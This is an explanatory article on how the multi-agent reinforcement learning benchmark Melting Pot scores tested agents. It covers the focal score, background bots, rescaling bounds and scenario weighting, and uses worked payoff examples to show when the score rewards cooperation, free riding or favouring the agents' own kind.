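# Whose Returns Count: Scoring the Tested Agents or Everyone in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Evaluation

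## What a test episode contains: players, populations and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and one agent's rewards can depend on what the others do. Researchers use such environments to study cooperation. They often test it by placing the agents they have trained in a game with players those agents have never met, then reducing the rewards to a single score. Both groups collect rewards, so the researchers must decide whose rewards to count. The choice matters because an agent can earn high rewards by working with the other players or by taking from them, and some scores don't distinguish the two.

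Much of the evidence comes from Melting Pot, a suite of games and tests from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 games and about 85 tests. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests in *Melting Pot 2.0*. A public competition in 2023, described in *Melting Pot Contest*, used the suite to test how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the high score* that 23 teams took part and that the final phase used 51 unseen tests. The Concordia Contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), has since extended the approach to agents built on large language models.

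### Games, policies and returns

Melting Pot's games are Markov games. A Markov game has a state, which is everything true of the game world at one moment, such as where each player stands, which apples are ripe and how dirty the river is. At every step, all N players choose an action simultaneously, the state changes by rules that may involve chance, and each player receives its own reward. The players see only part of the state, in most of the games a window of 11 by 11 squares, and they have to learn the rules by playing.

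A player's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the player has seen and done so far. An episode is one run of the game, typically about 1,000 steps, and a player's return is the total reward it collects in that episode. Leibo and colleagues write the expected return of player $i$ as $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ is the list of all the players' policies. A player's expected return depends on the other players' policies as well as its own, so the same policy may earn a lot among generous players and little among selfish ones.

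In a social dilemma, behaviour that benefits each individual leaves the group worse off. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the example of road traffic in *Melting Pot*, their public announcement of the suite. Each passenger benefits from getting there as fast as possible, but when every car is driven that way, the roads clog up.

There is an exact version for two players who each either cooperate or defect, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, take as their starting point. Four payoffs describe such a game: R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, T (temptation) for a player who defects on a cooperator, and S (sucker) for that cooperator. The game is a social dilemma when

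$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

Mutual cooperation must give players a higher return than mutual defection, the sucker's payoff, or taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear of being exploited (P > S), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a game of a thousand steps, no single action amounts to cooperating, so the 2017 paper defines a sequential social dilemma through whole policies. In Gathering, one of its games, two players collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Policies trained with scarce apples and long knock-outs used the beam often, while those trained with plentiful apples and short knock-outs used it less. Leibo and colleagues treated the aggressive policies as defecting and the peaceful ones as cooperating,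 matched them against each other, and calculated R, P, S and T from the returns. A game is a sequential social dilemma if these numbers satisfy the inequalities for at least one starting state. Gathering meets this condition, and its numbers form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cooperativeness is a matter of degree under this definition, so the researcher has to set cut-offs, and a policy that falls between them counts as neither cooperating nor defecting. The researcher labels policies by measuring behaviour (here, how often a player fires) and considers returns only afterwards. A reader can't tell from a high return alone which kind of policy earned it.

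Agents often train by self-play, in which every player comes from the same population. Some studies also test them this way. *CoDreamer* (2024), on agents that communicate, reports results on four Melting Pot games but doesn't use the suite's unfamiliar players. Self-play can be a poor guide to how agents fare with strangers, though. In Melting Pot's version of the Stag Hunt, a player can go for stag, which pays 4 if the partner also does and nothing otherwise, or for hare, which pays 2 regardless. Leibo and colleagues trained one group of agents on their individual rewards and another on rewards shared among all players. In self-play the two groups did about equally well, with average returns of 29.8 and 26.0. Among strangers who mostly went for hare, the agents trained on individual rewards still earned 28.6, while those trained on shared rewards earned 6.6, not far above the 1.3 earned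 by an agent acting at random. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large, and the paper plausibly attributes it to the second group having only learnt to cooperate with partners who also cooperate.

### The tested agents and their company

Melting Pot therefore separates the game from its players. The map, objects and rules make up the *substrate*. The agents under test are the *focal population*, and the remaining places go to a *background population* of pre-built bots that are not being tested. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of focal places. Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents first meet the bots during the test and do not learn from it.

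Formally, a population is a probability distribution over policies, and the test draws a policy for each focal place independently. A developer who enters one agent that always cleans and several that always eat therefore cannot count on getting exactly that mixture.

The number of focal players varies from scenario to scenario because agents may be deployed as a minority or a majority. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or most of the traffic, and the share can change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its product. The cars have to cope in either case. In *visitor mode*, bots outnumber focal players, and the usual test is whether the focal players can pick up the bots' conventions. In *resident mode*, focal players are the majority,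 and the test is whether the arrangements they have among themselves survive when a few bots join. Some of the 2021 scenarios split the places evenly between focal players and bots.

*Universalization mode* tests what happens if everyone behaves the same way. It uses no bots. The test draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every player's place. This is harsher than self-play, where different members of the population fill the places and may have divided the work among themselves. In one substrate, two chemical cycles must both keep running for the players to eat well. Agents trained there with the learning algorithm OPRE had an average return of 237.9 in self-play and 1.5 in universalization mode. Some of them had evidently learnt one part of the job and relied on others for the rest.

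### Four games

Four substrates, under the rules Agapiou and colleagues give, show a good range of the ways players can help or harm one another.

In **Clean Up**, seven players each get 1 point for every apple they collect from an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and they stop growing past a certain level of pollution. Cleaning the river helps every player, but it gives no points, and a player has to leave the orchard to do it.

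In **Commons Harvest**, apples are again worth 1 point. The probability per step that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares: 0.025 for three or more, 0.005 for two, 0.001 for one and 0 for none. A player alone on the map would therefore spare the last apple of a patch until the episode was nearly over, but when there are many players, each has a reason to take it before somebody else does.

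In **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix**, players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player fires a beam at another, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 (4 in the 2021 version) and the cooperator gets 0. Players can hold a mix of tokens, so one with three cooperate tokens and one defect token counts as 75% cooperative. Against a partner with one cooperate token and three defect tokens, that player gets about 1.06 points and the partner gets about 3.56.

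In **Territory: Rooms**, nine players start in separate rooms and claim walls by painting them. Each claimed wall then yields reward at a steady average rate. Players also carry a weapon, and two hits destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the episode. A removed player's walls become free to claim, so an invasion can earn the invader a lot of reward, but it can also start a war that leaves everyone with less.

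### How designers make the bots

The bots are also trained with reinforcement learning. Designers specify a bot's behaviour mostly by choosing what to reward, which need not be the game's own points. For one Commons Harvest scenario, they penalised bots for firing at anyone, which produced pacifist bots that still overharvest. Where no single reward will produce the behaviour, designers train several simple skills and write a short script that switches between them when particular events happen. They used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only while others are cleaning.

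The designers then train the bots with partners that include agents like those the bots will later face, because the bots must also cope with unfamiliar agents. Before adding a bot to a scenario, the designers run it with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it fails to do what they specified. This check catches gross failures, but it cannot cover every agent that people will later submit.

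Some of the bots retaliate. The "grim" bots in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix cooperate until partners have defected on them, once or several times depending on the scenario, and then defect on everybody until the episode ends. Other bots cooperate unconditionally. One scenario places one focal player among seven of these, and Agapiou and colleagues state that the focal player earns most by always defecting. In a Clean Up scenario, three focal players join four altruists who spend much of their time at the river and "do not react" if the focal players only eat. In a Territory: Rooms scenario, eight bots do nothing, and one focal player can take their share.

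Some of this is exploitation, in the sense of raising one's own return by lowering someone else's. Defecting on a cooperator plainly is, since it cuts the cooperator's payoff from 3 to 0. But the altruists in Clean Up rarely eat, so a visitor who eats takes little from them, and Agapiou and colleagues argue that the group does best if visitors leave the cleaning to the bots. A focal agent also doesn't know at the outset which sort of bot it has met. If it defects to find out, it gains against an unconditional cooperator but can ruin the rest of the episode against a grim one.

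### A public-good example

A game with a single move has the same conflict as Clean Up in a simpler form. Eight players start with 8 points each. A player who contributes gives up all 8, and every player, including the contributor, then receives 3. Contributing therefore leaves the contributor 5 points worse off and gives the other seven players 21 points in total.

Suppose two of the eight players are focal and the other six are bots that always contribute. If both focal players contribute, everyone gives up 8 points and receives 3 for each of the eight contributions, or 24. If both keep their points, there are six contributions. Each bot then ends with 6 × 3 = 18, and each focal player ends with 18 + 8 = 26.

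| Choice of the focal pair | Return of each focal player | Return of each bot |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 24 | 24 |
| Neither contributes | 26 | 18 |

When the focal players hold back, each of them gains 2 points and each of the six bots loses 6. Whether that result is better or worse depends on the score used. Melting Pot's main measure, the *focal score*, is the mean return of the focal players only. A *whole-population score* is the sum or mean of all eight players' returns. *Social outcome metrics* measure properties of the group, such as efficiency, equality, sustainability or peace.

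## Averaging the tested agents only

In the public-good example, the focal score is 26 if the two focal players keep their points and 24 if they contribute. This measure therefore favors keeping the points, regardless of the bots' losses. Melting Pot excludes the bots' returns by design, for reasons that are clearest from the formula.

### The formula

Take a substrate $\mathcal{M}$ with N players, m of whom are focal. A list of ones and zeros, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, marks each place as focal ($x_i = 1$) or as a bot's ($x_i = 0$). Write $f$ for the focal population and $g$ for the background population. Leibo and colleagues define the focal score, which they call focal per-capita return, as

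$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{x}, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1 \sim h_1} \cdots \mathbb{E}_{\pi_N \sim h_N} R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}),$$

where $h_i$ is $f$ for a focal place and $g$ for a bot's place. (Only the letter x differs from the paper, which uses c.)

In the formula, $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})$ is player $i$'s expected return, as before. Each $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policies that the test might draw for one place. Multiplying by $x_i$ keeps the focal players' returns and sets the bots' returns to zero, and dividing by $m$ gives the mean. If two focal players each get 26 and six bots each get 18, the score is (26 + 26) / 2 = 26. Nobody can calculate the expectations exactly for a game like Clean Up, so testers run many episodes and average the results. Tešić and colleagues report that most entries played 80 episodes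 of each scenario in the final phase of the 2023 contest.

The bots still affect the score, but only through their effect on the focal players' returns. A focal player who helps a bot and gets help back raises the score, and one who provokes a bot into retaliating lowers it. Harming a bot that doesn't respond does not lower the score. Leibo and colleagues treat the bots as part of the game itself, since averaging over the bots' behaviour turns the N-player substrate into an equivalent m-player game. The bots are then part of the surroundings, like the river in Clean Up, so there is no reason to score them.

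When there are no bots, as in self-play and universalization mode, m equals N and the focal score is everyone's mean return. These tests can't distinguish agents that are good to everyone from agents that are good only to their own kind, because the agents never meet any other kind.

The mean also does not show how rewards are divided among the focal players. In Commons Harvest: Closed, apples grow in rooms with a single entrance, so one player can shut the others out and harvest the room sustainably. Agapiou and colleagues note that players could instead take turns, and that this could bring the group just as much with less inequality. They have never seen agents learn to do this, and they acknowledge that the focal score would not reward it.

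### Why the designers made it the main score

Leibo and colleagues wanted a main measure that was rigorous and easy to interpret, exposed unsolved problems, and let researchers compare algorithms. The focal score suits that purpose because every algorithm faces the same bots in a given scenario. Apart from chance, a difference between two scores therefore reflects how well the two sets of focal players did for themselves. An average over all players would be harder to interpret, because with one focal player among eight, seven of the eight returns would be the bots'.

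Agapiou and colleagues add that many other reasonable measures don't work across the whole suite. Some substrates are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss. The players' returns in such a game always sum to zero, but the focal score still rises when the focal players win more often. In the 2021 experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" versions of their agents, which learn from rewards shared among all players, but not on the zero-sum substrates, where the shared reward would always have been zero.

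The zero-sum argument only rules out using total return as the single measure for every substrate. Agapiou and colleagues report that a clear majority of the scenarios have mixed incentives, so the total in those scenarios varies with how the players act. The designers could have scored the zero-sum games one way and the rest another, though this would have made the benchmark less uniform. Both Melting Pot papers also propose measuring the bots' returns as a secondary metric for judging whether trained agents are suitable for practical use. They recommend the focal score for comparing algorithms and do not claim that it measures how the agents affect others.

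### The case for it as a test of cooperation

One can still defend the focal score as a test of cooperation, though the defence depends less on the formula than on the range of scenarios in which testers use it. Leibo and colleagues require a population of agents to do well in many situations where players depend on one another, deal effectively with individuals they have never met, and pass the test of "what if everyone behaved like that?". The developer must submit one population for all the scenarios without knowing which bots it will meet or how many places it will fill.

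An agent that always takes what it can does well among unconditional cooperators but badly among grim bots once it has provoked them. It also does badly in resident mode, where most of the players it meets come from its own population, and in universalization mode, where all of them are copies of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. An agent that cooperates with everyone does well among agents like itself but loses to defectors. To score well in all of these settings, an agent has to work out what kind of players it is with and adapt. It would not need to do this in a test with fixed partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* similarly criticizes current benchmarks, most of which use either fixed partners or fully competitive games.

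The published results give this defence some support. When Agapiou and colleagues compared ordinary agents with prosocial ones, the ordinary agents scored higher on average, but the prosocial agents did best in several social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents learnt policies significantly better than acting at random. So a high focal score can come from cooperation. The prosocial agents' lower average isn't good evidence against cooperation, because shared rewards make learning harder. An agent that is rewarded when others do the work gets little information about what it should do itself, and may become what the literature calls a "lazy agent".

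Yet according to the designers' own notes, the focal players score highest in many scenarios by taking from others. In Coins, for example, two players collect coins in two colours, one for each player. Any coin gives 1 point to the player who picks it up, but a coin in the partner's colour also takes 2 points from the partner. If the partner is a bot that always keeps to its own colour, Agapiou and colleagues state that the focal player maximises its score by ignoring colour. In another scenario, the bot retaliates. If the focal player takes three of its coins within 150 steps, the bot also ignores colour for the next 150 steps. Because of this retaliation, the focal player does best by leaving the bot's coins alone, even though each stolen coin does the same harm as in the first scenario.

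### When contributing raises the score

With bots that don't respond, the number of focal players becomes decisive. Suppose a contribution costs the contributor c and gives b to each of the N players, including the contributor. If all m focal players contribute, each of them pays c once and receives b from each of the m contributions, on top of anything the bots provide. Contributing therefore changes each focal player's return by mb − c, and it raises the focal score only when

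$$m \cdot b > c.$$

A contribution benefits the group as a whole when $N \cdot b > c$, because all N players receive b. A player that maximizes its own return contributes only when $b > c$.

In the public-good example, b is 3, c is 8 and N is 8. Every contribution gives the group 24 points and takes 8 from the contributor, so it raises total welfare by 16. The focal score follows a different pattern, as this table shows for bots that always contribute.

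| Focal players (m) | Focal score if they all contribute | Focal score if none does | Effect of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 29 | −5 |
| 2 | 24 | 26 | −2 |
| 3 | 24 | 23 | +1 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | +4 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | +7 |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | +16 |

Focal players score higher by free riding when there are one or two of them among the eight players, and by contributing when there are three or more. Free riding therefore gives a higher score only in visitor mode, and not in every case there, since three focal players are still a minority. In resident mode, which starts at five focal players, contributing always gives the higher score.

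That last result depends on the numbers. If each contribution gave everyone 1.5 points instead of 3, the group would still gain 12 points for the 8 the contributor gives up. But contributing would raise the focal players' score only if there were at least six of them (6 × 1.5 = 9), so a resident majority of five would score higher by free riding (5 × 1.5 = 7.5). Whether focal players are the majority is therefore only a rough guide to what a scenario rewards, which depends on how m compares with c/b.

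The condition also implies that the focal score is a team score. When one focal player contributes, the focal players' combined return changes by mb − c, whatever the others do. The best focal population would therefore act as if each member valued the other members' points as much as its own and the bots' points not at all. This can require cooperation within the team. With five focal players, each would still gain 5 points by holding back, because it loses 8 points by contributing and gets only 3 back. If all five hold back, the score drops from 24 to 17. Agents that Leibo and colleagues trained selfishly on single scenarios of Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open fell short because of this kind of problem, and the paper suggests that sharing rewards within the group might work better.

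Some free riding inside the team also has little effect on a team score. If one of three focal players holds back while the other two contribute, that player ends with 29 points and the others with 21 each. The mean falls only from 24 to 23.67.

When agents train in self-play on shared rewards, everyone belongs to the same population, so m equals N and the agents learn to contribute whenever N·b exceeds c. If two of them later join six bots that always contribute, they will contribute too and earn 24 points each, 2 fewer than they could have. Under the focal score, this counts as a failure to adapt, which in a sense it is, although the group as a whole is better off.

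Designers can change visitors' incentives by using bots that respond to what the visitors do. If the visitors' contributions induce $k$ more bots to contribute, the condition becomes $(m + k) \cdot b > c$. Two visitors who bring in one bot now gain by contributing, since 3 × 3 = 9 exceeds $c$, and so does a lone visitor who brings in two. Some of the Clean Up bots work roughly this way, cleaning the river only when enough other players are cleaning it. But such bots may need only a little cooperation. In one scenario, two visitors join five of these bots, and Agapiou and colleagues observe that once the cleaning has started, the bots keep one another at it. The visitors can then free-ride without losing the bots' contributions.

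Another substrate, Externality Mushrooms, shows how far a real game can depart from the simple condition. Five players eat mushrooms. A red one gives 1 point to the player who eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided equally among all five, or 0.4 each. Choosing green over red means giving up 1 point to provide 0.4 for everybody. Under the condition, this should raise the focal players' combined score if there are three of them (3 × 0.4 = 1.2), but not if there are only one or two. The case of a lone focal player among four bots that prefer green mushrooms fits this. Agapiou and colleagues write that a successful focal player there eats red mushrooms when it can and exploits the bots.

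They also describe a resident scenario with three focal players and two such bots, where they say the focal players can eat only red mushrooms because the bots will eat enough green mushrooms to keep new ones growing. The simple sum is misleading here partly because it leaves out time. A green mushroom freezes the player who eats it for five steps, whereas a red one takes no time to digest, so a player who chooses green gives up more than 1 point. Resident mode can therefore reward free riding as well.

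### Recognising one's own kind

A contributor to a public good can't choose who benefits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing which players are focal is valuable because a player can treat each partner differently.

Suppose there are three focal players and five bots, and every pair plays once. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each focal player meets two other focal players and five bots. If the focal players defect on everyone and the bots all cooperate, each focal player gets 2 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 27. If the focal players instead cooperate with each other and defect only on the bots, each gets 2 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 31. The table gives the returns for each combination, with the focal player's first and the bot's second.

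| Focal players' behaviour | Bots always cooperate (focal / bot) | Bots always defect (focal / bot) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 21 / 21 | 6 / 19 |
| Defect on everyone | 27 / 12 | 7 / 7 |
| Cooperate only with own kind | 31 / 12 | 11 / 7 |

Under the focal score, cooperating only with one's own kind ranks first against both types of bot, and cooperating with everyone ranks last against both. The focal players need no information about the bots to get the top score, because they only have to recognise one another and defect against everyone else.

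The focal players' share of the population matters less once they can recognize one another. Without recognition, resident mode discourages defection because a defector mostly hurts its own team. With seven focal players and one bot that always cooperates, each focal player earns 21 if they all cooperate with everyone and only 11 if they all defect on everyone. But if they cooperate with one another and defect only on the bot, each earns 23. In general, when every pair meets once, defecting on everyone beats cooperating with everyone only if there are at least as many cooperating bots as focal players. Defecting only on the bots always earns each focal player 2 more points per bot than cooperating with everyone.

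Chicken in the Matrix has the same pattern, with a larger penalty for failing to discriminate between partners. Two players who both play "dove" get 3 each, and two who both play "hawk" get nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. In one resident scenario, five focal players meet three bots that always play dove, and Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal players can score high by playing hawk. But if each pair meets once, focal players who all play hawk against everyone get only 15 each, compared with 21 if they all play dove throughout. They get 27 each if they play dove with each other and hawk with the bots.

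Treating players differently need not be hostile. A reciprocator does so based on what the others have done, not where they come from. For a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario with six focal players and two bots that always defect, Agapiou and colleagues recommend cooperating with focal players and defecting on the bots. Since the focal players don't know who is who, they should probably start by cooperating and then defect only on those who have defected on them. Against bots like these, reciprocity and favouring one's own kind soon lead to the same behaviour. But if the bots cooperate, a reciprocator has no grounds for defecting and earns 21, while a player who favours its own kind earns 31 and so gets a much higher focal score.

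Bots that retaliate can reverse this order. One Melting Pot scenario also has three focal players and five bots, but these are grim bots, which retaliate after one, two or three defections. For simplicity, suppose that every pair meets once per round and that all five bots retaliate from the round after a first defection. Focal players who cooperate with everyone each earn 21 per round. Those who cooperate only with each other earn 31 in the first round and 11 in each later round. Both totals are 42 after two rounds, but after three the players who cooperate with everyone lead by 63 to 53. Over an episode with many meetings, the early gain would be very small by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues accordingly expect conditional cooperators to do well in this scenario. Whether the focal score rewards exploitation therefore depends heavily on how many of the bots retaliate.

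### Why the protocol makes recognition harder but does not prevent it

Agents can identify each other by how they act. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this a "handshake". They wanted to produce teams that solved a cooperative game in different ways, so they rewarded agents for doing well with their own teammates and badly with partners from other teams. Agents can achieve both directly by identifying their partner and sabotaging the game if it is a stranger. In an example from Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen, one player puts a plate down in an odd place. A teammate will pick it up. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is an outsider, and the first player starts to sabotage the cooking. If both players signal in the first step, each can tell by the second whether the signals match.

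Melting Pot has two rules that get in the way of this. The first is that a policy is drawn separately for each focal place, so the same policy may turn up several times and another not at all. A developer therefore can't tell player 3 that players 1 and 5 are its teammates, or give one agent the signal and another the reply. Leibo and colleagues say they wanted to penalise populations that rely on a fixed division of labour. But every focal policy still comes from the same population, so a developer can build the same signal and reply into all of them. The simplest way is to submit just one policy, which the 2023 contest allowed, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. Every focal player is then a copy that opens the game in the same way.

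The second rule is zero-shot testing, which means that the agents can't learn during the test or study the bots' habits in advance. They don't need to do either, because they only have to know the habits of their own kind and treat everyone else as a stranger. An agent whose policy never changes can still make a signal, watch for the reply and choose between two ways of playing. The contest also banned communication between agents except through their actions in the game, but agents can use those actions for a handshake.

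Such signals are hard to use in practice. Players see only a small part of the map, signaling takes time they could spend earning rewards, and a bot might make the right movement by accident. In some substrates all players look alike, so an agent that loses sight of a teammate may have to identify it again. Ordinary self-play also gives agents no reason to invent a signal, since they never meet a stranger. Sarkar and colleagues saw handshakes emerge because they rewarded agents for failing with outsiders. The focal score includes no such reward, so recognition helps only where agents can gain by exploiting outsiders or lose by trusting them. However, Melting Pot lets developers train agents however they like, as long as they don't use the test scenarios. Developers can add strangers of their own to the training games, or write the signal by hand, as one team in the 2023 contest did.

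Sarkar and colleagues prevented handshakes by changing the training. In their method, mixed-play, the opening of an episode mixes moves made with teammates and moves made with outsiders. At a random moment, without notice, the player is back with its own team and is rewarded for playing well. An early mismatch then no longer shows that sabotage will be rewarded. Melting Pot's testers can't require this, because they don't control how developers train. They could perhaps get a similar effect by switching the policy that controls a player partway through an episode, so that an early signal no longer guaranteed a friendly partner later. But that would also penalise agents that remember who has cooperated with them and respond in kind, an ability that many of the scenarios are designed to test.

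## Rescaling returns and averaging over scenarios

A benchmark has many scenarios, each with its own focal score. Returns differ widely in scale between games, so an average of raw returns would mostly reflect the games with the largest numbers. To avoid this, testers convert the returns in each scenario to a common scale before averaging them. Both the rescaling and the averaging affect which behaviour ranks highest.

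### How the rescaling works

Min-max rescaling sets a floor L and a ceiling H for each scenario. A focal score of R then becomes

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{R - L}{H - L}.$$

If the floor is 10 and the ceiling is 50, agents that collect 30 points get a rescaled score of (30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5.

Agapiou and colleagues use two agents to find rough bounds. A *random agent*, which ignores what it sees and picks every action with equal probability, is meant to give the lower bound. An *exploiter*, which trains on the test scenario itself for a billion steps to maximize only its own return, is meant to give the upper bound. The agents under test train for just as long, but only on the substrate.

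The intended ceiling is therefore what a selfish agent can earn once it knows how to profit from those particular bots. If the bots retaliate, the exploiter can learn to cooperate, and a score near 1 then requires cooperation. If the bots always cooperate, the exploiter can learn to defect. An agent that cooperates with these bots then scores below 1, and its score looks the same as that of an agent that tried to defect but did it badly.

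### Where the bounds fail

The exploiter is not always the best agent, and the random agent is not always the worst, so Agapiou and colleagues give 0 to the worst agent in each scenario and 1 to the best. They list several scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play, including three scenarios of a team paintball game, four cooking scenarios in which the partner never moves, and the Clean Up scenario in which four focal players have to feed three free riders. In five scenarios of a rock-paper-scissors game, an exploiter trained with a different algorithm did well, so the problem was how the original exploiter was trained. In the other scenarios where the exploiter failed, the best ordinary agent sets the ceiling, and a score of 1 may only mean that it was less bad than the others. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look artificially high in these cases.

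The ceiling can also be too low when a scenario has several focal places, because exploiters that each learn from their own return may fail to cooperate, as happened with the selfishly trained agents in Clean Up.

In the Collaborative Cooking scenario with a skilled partner, the random agent was meant to set the bottom of the scale, but it outscored every trained agent and set the top. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

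Coins has the opposite problem, a floor that is far too low. The random agent's return is a large negative number, while agents that take coins of both colours earn about zero and agents that cooperate can earn a lot. To take invented numbers, if random play earns −80 and the ceiling is 20, agents that earn 0 get a rescaled score of 0.8. All the trained agents scored well for this reason, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learnt to cooperate.

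The bounds also determine how much each scenario counts in the average. When two teams play the same scenario, the difference between their rescaled scores is

$$\frac{R_A - R_B}{H - L}.$$

The floor cancels out of the numerator, but it still affects the width of the range, which is the denominator. A difference of 10 points adds 0.5 to a team's lead if the range is 20 points wide, but only 0.1 if it is 100 points wide. A poorly chosen floor in one scenario therefore changes that scenario's weight in the overall ranking, even though the same rule applies to every team's score.

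### Which bounds the 2023 contest used

*Melting Pot Contest* describes its scaling in two ways. In one place it gives the bounds as the best and worst scores of the baseline agents reported in *Melting Pot 2.0*. In another it mentions a random policy and an exploiter.

AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, told participants in *Evaluation Score Update* that the leaderboard at first used the exploiter as the ceiling and the random agent as the floor. The organisers then noticed that this differed from the 2022 paper and switched to the best and worst baselines for both the leaderboard and the final evaluation. The notice adds that the two rules give the same bounds in most scenarios, which suggests that the exploiter and the random agent were among the baselines.

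The organisers expected no significant change in the ranking because the switch would rescale all teams' scores by the same factor, but this is only true within a scenario. If the range widens in some scenarios and not in others, the affected scenarios count for less in the average, and two teams with close scores can swap places. The old rule was also unreliable where the exploiter had done no better than random play, as in one of the contest's development scenarios, Clean Up with three free riders. A range close to zero turns tiny differences into huge scores, and a negative range gives the higher score to the team with the lower return.

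It is unclear how the organisers set the bounds for the final phase. Its 51 scenarios were new, so the 2022 paper contains no results for them. The organisers may have rerun the old baselines, but the contest report's account of the scoring doesn't cover this.

According to AIcrowd's contest page, a team's score in each game was its mean score over that game's scenarios, and its final score was the mean over the four games. Nine of the 22 development scenarios were in Clean Up and three were in Allelopathic Harvest, a game about planting berries. Each Allelopathic Harvest scenario therefore made up 1/12 of the total, three times as much as each Clean Up scenario, which made up 1/36.

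### How the mix of bots sets the incentive

Whatever the bounds, an average over scenarios depends on which bots are in them. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, some bots might always cooperate, while the others are grim bots that retaliate after a single defection.

| Focal player | Return against an unconditional cooperator | Return against a bot that retaliates forever |
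|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| Always cooperates | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Plays at random | 40 on average | about 12 on average |

If a share q of the scenarios contain retaliating bots, the constant defector averages 50 − 36q and the constant cooperator averages 30. The cooperator comes out ahead only when

$$30 > 50 - 36q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

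With retaliating bots in half of the scenarios, the defector still leads by 32 to 30. In a longer game the initial gain from defecting matters less, so the share of scenarios with retaliating bots needed to erase the defector's lead falls towards one half. At 50 rounds, which is fairly typical for trained agents in Melting Pot's two-player version, that share is about 51%.

Adding bots that always defect helps the defector. It earns 10 against them, while a constant cooperator earns nothing and a player who copies the partner's last move earns 9. If each kind makes up a third of the bots, the defector averages 24.7, the copier 23 and the cooperator 20.

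Rescaling can change the threshold substantially. Suppose the floor is the random player's return and the ceiling is the best possible return. The range is then 40 to 50 against unconditional cooperators and about 12 to 32 against retaliating bots, where the best plan is to defect only in the last round. Because the range against unconditional cooperators is half as wide, each point there counts double. The constant cooperator scores −1 against them because it earns less than random play, and it needs retaliating bots in about 71% of the scenarios to come out ahead. If the floor is instead the worst return of any agent, including a constant cooperator, both ranges are 20 points wide and the threshold returns to 5/9, or about 56%. With retaliating bots in 60% of the scenarios, the constant cooperator therefore loses with the first floor and wins with the second.

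These thresholds come from comparing two fixed policies. An agent that could tell the bots apart would earn 50 from the unconditional cooperators and at least 30 from the others, which beats constant cooperation in any mix that contains both. Adding retaliating bots makes indiscriminate defection a poor strategy, but an agent still gains by exploiting the bots that never retaliate.

The mix varies widely between games. Agapiou and colleagues state that the focal player in Coins does best by cooperating in four scenarios and by defecting in three. Cooperation is therefore the better choice in 57% of them, just above 5/9, although the payoffs are different. In Gift Refinements, a token triples when one player gives it to another, and the bots in four of the seven scenarios keep giving to a focal player who gives nothing back.

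The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the contest's 22 development scenarios. The table below groups them based on the descriptions by Agapiou and colleagues, with the paper's scenario numbers. The last two columns show each group's weight if all scenarios count equally and if all games do.

| What the bots do | Scenarios | Weight by scenario | Weight by game |
|---|---|---|---|
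| Carry on as before when focal players take advantage of them | Clean Up 0, 7; Prisoner's Dilemma 0, 1; Territory 2, 3 | 27% | 26% |
| Retaliate, or help only if others do | Clean Up 4, 5, 6, 8; Prisoner's Dilemma 3, 4, 5 | 32% | 24% |
| Free-ride, defect or attack from the start | Clean Up 1; Prisoner's Dilemma 2; Territory 0, 1 | 18% | 19% |
| Follow a convention or a fixed timetable | Allelopathic Harvest 0, 1, 2; Clean Up 2, 3 | 23% | 31% |

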